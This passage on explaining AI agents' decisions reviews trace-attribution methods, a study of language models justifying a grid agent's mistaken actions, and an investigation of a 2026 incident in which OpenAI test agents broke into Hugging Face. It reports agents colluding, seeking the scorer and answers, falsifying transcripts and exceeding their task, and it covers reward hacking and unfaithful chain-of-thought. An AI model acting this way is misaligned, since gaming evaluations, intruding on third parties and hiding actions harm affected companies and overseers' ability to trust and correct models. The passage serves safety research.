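Like Debrief's tests on its simulated pilot, the method experiments on the program that made the decision, so it gives better evidence of a cause than a summary of the trace does. But like Debrief, it can miss both causes of a decision if either would have been enough by itself. The human markings show only that its answers looked right to people, who had no direct way of knowing what had influenced the model.

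### Asking about one part of an action

Companies that use a commercial model often cannot obtain the probabilities that Qian and colleagues' method needs. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, as well as the fact that a single action can have several explanations. When an airline's agent cancels a reservation, the decision to cancel may come from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, while the reservation number comes from the customer's original request. The method therefore takes both an action and a question about it, such as "Which policy governed this action?"

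It uses small, openly available models to analyse the record. For each question, it constructs an alternative in which the agent does not commit itself to the part of the action in question, such as the reservation number. This serves as a foil. The method then calculates how much a tiny change in each word of the record would alter the small model's preference between the real action and the alternative. It gives extra weight to words related to the question and combines the results for each step:

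score of a step = (1/√n) × Σ a<sub>i</sub> exp(R<sub>i</sub>/τ)

Here n is the number of words in the step, a<sub>i</sub> is the small model's sensitivity to word i, R<sub>i</sub> is that word's similarity to the question, and τ controls how much similarity counts. Dividing by √n reduces the advantage of long steps. Three small models each rank the steps. If they agree on the top step, the method selects it; otherwise, a fourth model chooses from the leading candidates.

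Liu and colleagues built a set of 1,396 questions about simulated runs, each with a source step that people had checked. On the 1,041 questions in the main test, their method found the correct source 64.5 per cent of the time. The best of the large commercial models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4.6, managed 60.4 per cent after reading the record. The averages conceal big differences between types of question:

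| Question | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy governed the action? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a detail of the action come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which earlier failure led to the action? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to an unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The method is poor at tracing details to their source because it often selects a later mention. In one run, a postcode first appeared in a tool's response at step 12, but the method identified the source as step 17, where the agent reused it. The large model is the better choice for finding out where an agent got a wrong address, while the new method is better for checking which policy the agent applied.

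Liu and colleagues also tested the first stage of Qian and colleagues' method, which replays one item at a time. With the three small models, it ranked the correct source first 26, 0.1 and 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38, 57 and 54 per cent for a single small model using the new method. This is not a fair test of the original proposal, because Qian and colleagues measured the probabilities of the model that had acted, whereas Liu and colleagues used small models to replay another model's decisions, without using the question.

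Some answers were also open to dispute. GPT-5.6 proposed the correct sources and people reviewed them. For 17.6 per cent of the answers, at least one reviewer flagged a plausible alternative. The new method kept its overall lead when the researchers left these out. A separate test measured how often it could find the exact step where a failed run had gone wrong. It succeeded on 24 per cent of one set of runs and 16 per cent of another, which was better than earlier methods, but random guessing would have achieved 19 and 4 per cent.

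Liu and colleagues state that their method traces information through the visible record and does not reveal causes inside the acting model. For example, it can show that a policy in the record supports a cancellation, but not that the policy made the agent cancel. Their results illustrate this difference, as some small models that were worse at reproducing the agent's actions were better at finding the sources.

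### Models that defend another agent's mistakes

A language model can also make another agent's bad action sound reasonable when asked to explain it. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studied an agent that estimated electricity demand from German data and adjusted generation every hour. A separate language model received the agent's estimates, forecast and action, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for a human operator.

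The researchers selected cases where the agent had changed generation in the wrong direction. They counted an action as wrong if demand then moved the other way and the agent's own planner had rated an option in the opposite direction as better. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of 20 of these actions, and Gemini justified 19 of 20. The models quoted the figures correctly but described the mistakes as saving money, smoothing demand or following the forecast.

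The prompt probably contributed to this. It asked the model to explain why the agent had chosen the action, which implies that there was a good reason, and added, "Focus on the practical grid implications, not the math." Raval and colleagues regard their rates as upper limits under a prompt that encouraged agreement. They argue that real systems use similar prompts, but they did not test a neutral one, such as one asking whether the action fitted the situation.

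Their records also don't show how they chose the 20 cases, and they settled on the exact definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. All the cases came from about eight days of data. The largest possible adjustment was 5 megawatts on a grid of about 50,000, so none of these actions would have noticeably affected the supply. The study therefore shows that these models could readily defend a poor choice, but gives little idea of how often they would do so elsewhere. The researchers didn't test whether operators would have believed the explanations.

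Even a better prompt would not have fixed a problem in the system's design: the planner chose actions by comparing numerical scores that the language model never received. The model could describe circumstances in which an action might make sense, but it could not report the comparison that led to the choice. Raval and colleagues suggest making the model compare each action with the next-best one, though they have not tested this. That comparison would be more informative if the model also received the planner's scores.

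### The illusion of explanation

Many language-model agents display their reasoning as they work, and users may take this text for an explanation. Ehsan, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, argue that people need to understand the chain of actions an agent could set off, the risks involved and why it takes so long to respond. According to Vineis and colleagues, Ehsan's group also warns that showing a model's reasoning can create an illusion of explainability, and that people need both access to an agent's reasoning and help understanding its behaviour.

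The argument holds even when the reasoning is accurate. A customer who receives forty pages of it may assume that the company has explained its decision, although she cannot find the sentence that mattered. If the stated reasoning did not produce the action, she has even less of an explanation.

The reasoning is still worth showing, because an investigator can compare it with the rest of the record. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the action that followed and the result, and noting any mismatches. In the rental case, the company could show the agent's note about the heating beside the owner's message, and the customer would see the mistake at once.

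*Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) proposes that agents should also explain their uncertainty and how they coordinate their work, partly to keep people from trusting them too much. Most of the methods above examine a run only after it has finished, but *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool that lets people inspect a programming agent's trace while it works, follow how one step depends on another and intervene where a problem begins. With a similar tool, an employee at the rental company could have corrected the note about the heating before the agent cancelled the booking.

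## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and the question of motive

Investigators relied mainly on execution traces when they tried to explain why hundreds of AI agents had attacked a company that had no part in their task. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although OpenAI had not told them to. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, according to its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

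The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent had to use that weakness to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to the instructions, any other approach would fail. But some tasks were impossible because the weakness could not be used to obtain the flag. ExploitGym's developers put the share of impossible tasks at 30 to 40 per cent.

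Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating. A month later, however, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the test's scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

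### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- Which models took part?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
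- Did they collaborate?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

They did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. In Malle's terms, they looked for the agents' reasons but not the causal history of those reasons. METR itself thinks a full investigation should cover both. The Decoder reports that such an investigation would also cover whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That could take weeks or months.

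The investigators had two main sets of records. The first contained more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. The second contained about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, which recorded their actions and stated reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal research model that about 95 per cent of the agents used, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. The other agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model.

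OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators tested this selection by searching it for the agents that had sent 15 messages about the attack. They found the senders of only three, though OpenAI later found three more. OpenAI then provided a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message channel. A check of 100 random messages against this set found the exact action that had sent 93 of them and the likely sender of six more. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the final set covers slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on that channel. Some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts, but the investigators found only small, obvious tests.

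No one could read so much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol. It searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators checked where they could. They found that it made mistakes, including inventing differences between two sets of transcripts, and that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The model had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

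OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators and acknowledge that this affected some of the wording, but they stand by their conclusions. They call their answers preliminary and are less confident in them than they would be for a simpler incident.

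### The case for the scorer

The agents already had the answers, which is the best evidence that they were not simply seeking them. Within hours of making contact with each other, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had concluded from reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym that the scorer would also examine how each agent had obtained its flag and fail those that had cheated. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

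The agents' behaviour fits this mistaken belief. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the message channel was about how to make a flag seem honestly obtained. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information about the scorer for the others. An agent interested only in an answer to its own task would have had no reason to do that.

The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Most agents gave several reasons:

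| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or credentials for general use | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published by Redwood, accordingly describes learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason. But at least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both of the reasons in the first two rows, so the table does little to show which mattered more. For that, Wijk and colleagues rely on a further judgement by GPT-5.6 Sol, which classed the main motive as the scorer for about 60 per cent of the agents and as solutions or records of other attempts for about 30 per cent. They had no time to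 check these classifications carefully, and they point out that an agent might want records of other attempts because these could reveal how the scorer worked.

### The case for answers

OpenAI uses much of the same evidence but reaches a different conclusion. Its report states that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats this as reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward in a way its designers did not intend.

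What the agents took partly supports this view. They downloaded private files belonging to CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The search for a way into Hugging Face had begun when one agent noticed a restricted collection of another model's attempts at CyberGym. An agent that later became a leading coordinator of the attack wrote that it might find earlier agents' logs for its exact task. In May, during training, an agent had already searched Hugging Face for a file that its task required. That search had nothing to do with ExploitGym's scorer.

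In both accounts, the agents wanted to pass without doing the task as intended. The accounts differ on what the agents hoped to find, and the answer may depend on which alternative the questioner has in mind. The agents' belief about the scorer explains why they didn't simply submit the flags they had, while the datasets stored at Hugging Face better explain why they chose that company over another.

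Neither motive explains why the agents did not give up. OpenAI's figures suggest that the impossible tasks contributed to their persistence. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This ratio exaggerates how much difficulty inclined an individual agent to cheat, because agents that solved their tasks quickly had less time to find other agents. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when allowed to reason for longer.

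Some agents may have joined the attack simply because others were doing so. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been using the channel for at least four hours before the attack joined in. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that agents often joined an existing project without thinking much about whether it would help them.

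The transcripts are evidence against Fortune's suggestion that the agents may not have considered their behaviour cheating. Many agents stated that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, but such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

### What each explanation would fix

If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the temptation by keeping solutions out of places an agent might look. That would have done little to stop agents that already had the flags and wanted to know how the scorer would judge them. For those agents, OpenAI would need to protect the scorer and either remove the impossible tasks or give credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

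Telling the agents the truth, that OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, might have prevented the attack. But the agents could then have submitted the flags they had. OpenAI would have received false scores and might not have noticed.

Both motives may also have come from habits that training had rewarded. OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found that cheating had increased during those that contributed to the internal model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. If such rewards produced the behaviour, protecting one scorer or one set of answers would not remove the model's tendency to look for shortcuts.

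OpenAI plans to strengthen its security, monitor its models' stated reasoning, change how it trains them and improve its response to incidents. Better isolation would help whatever the motive was, but the design of tests and training depends more on which explanation is right.

### How far to trust stated reasoning

The case for the scorer rests largely on what the agents wrote, but models often leave out things that influenced them, much as people invent reasons for their choices. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its stated reasoning mentioned using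 it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for choosing a wrong answer indicated by a hint. The model learned to choose that answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six versions of the experiment it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

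These discouraging results came from simple hints, which a model can follow without writing anything down. More than 40 researchers from several AI companies and institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that difficult tasks are different, because a model has to use its written reasoning as working memory. They considered reading that reasoning a valuable but fragile way to detect bad intentions, because later training methods could weaken it. METR tested a similar idea in 2025 by making the hints too complicated to use without working through them. The models' written reasoning almost always showed that they had used the hints.

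Measurements of monitorability, or how well an observer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, are also mixed. OpenAI researchers reported in December 2025 that longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor. But OpenAI has since said that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began to release in September 2026. Investigators of a future incident may therefore learn less from the model's reasoning.

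The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days on complicated plans, so their reasoning is probably a better guide to those plans than the hint experiments would suggest. It is weaker evidence of why they adopted the plans. An agent that joined mainly because training had rewarded similar behaviour might never mention this, and GPT-5.6 Sol could not have counted a reason that no agent wrote down. The hint experiments show that models leave out influences, but they don't show that the reasons models do give are false. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that interest in the scorer played a part, but much less safe to call it the main cause.

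### Testing an inferred motive

Agreement between runs can help corroborate a stated motive. Here 97 of 100 agents agreed, but they were not independent. Nearly all of them were copies of one model, and they had been reading each other's messages about the scorer. Similar reasoning in agents that had never seen those messages would be more convincing.

Researchers could also run the same tasks in a sealed simulation, with a scorer that really did check how agents had obtained their flags. They would give half of the agents a full description of the scorer at the start. Without the check, agents that read the description could submit their flags and stop, whatever their motive. If agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer, those given the description should be much less likely than the others to attack a simulated version of the company. If they had mainly wanted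 solutions, the description should make little difference.

OpenAI has run a related experiment for a different purpose. In preliminary tests, agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall by more than 99 per cent when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. This shows that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting, but it does not show which motive was behind it. A test of motive would ideally use the internal model, because results from GPT-5.6 Sol might not apply to it, but OpenAI would have to bring the internal model back into use.

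Finally, researchers can examine a model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a difficult mathematical question after a user had suggested an answer. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, but it had worked backwards from the user's suggestion. The investigators of the July incident had only text to work from, but researchers could try to find internal activity that represents the scorer in the Hugging Face agents, suppress it and see whether the agents still attack. This would be much harder for a run lasting days than for one answer, and the methods are still imperfect.

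### Whether "motive" is the right word

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to describe a system as having beliefs and desires if this reliably predicts what it will do. On this view, the word "motive" suits the agents well. Someone who knew that the agents wanted to pass, and that they believed the scorer would examine their methods, could have predicted that they would not submit the flags. A description of the computations inside the model would have been no practical help.

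The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has warned that words such as "believes" and "knows" encourage people to assume too much about language models. The same is true of "motive", which implies a single, settled purpose, whereas these agents gave several reasons at once and took up projects that others proposed. A reader of an investigator's post on the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested a simpler account, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This explanation still gives the agents a goal, but it does not require a separate motive for each thing they did.

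Some agents described their help for others as "altruistic". The word is useful as long as it makes a testable claim. If it means that the agents would work on other agents' tasks with nothing to gain, their behaviour supports it. If it means that they cared about the other agents, the transcripts cannot show whether it is true, because a model trained on human writing could produce the same words either way.
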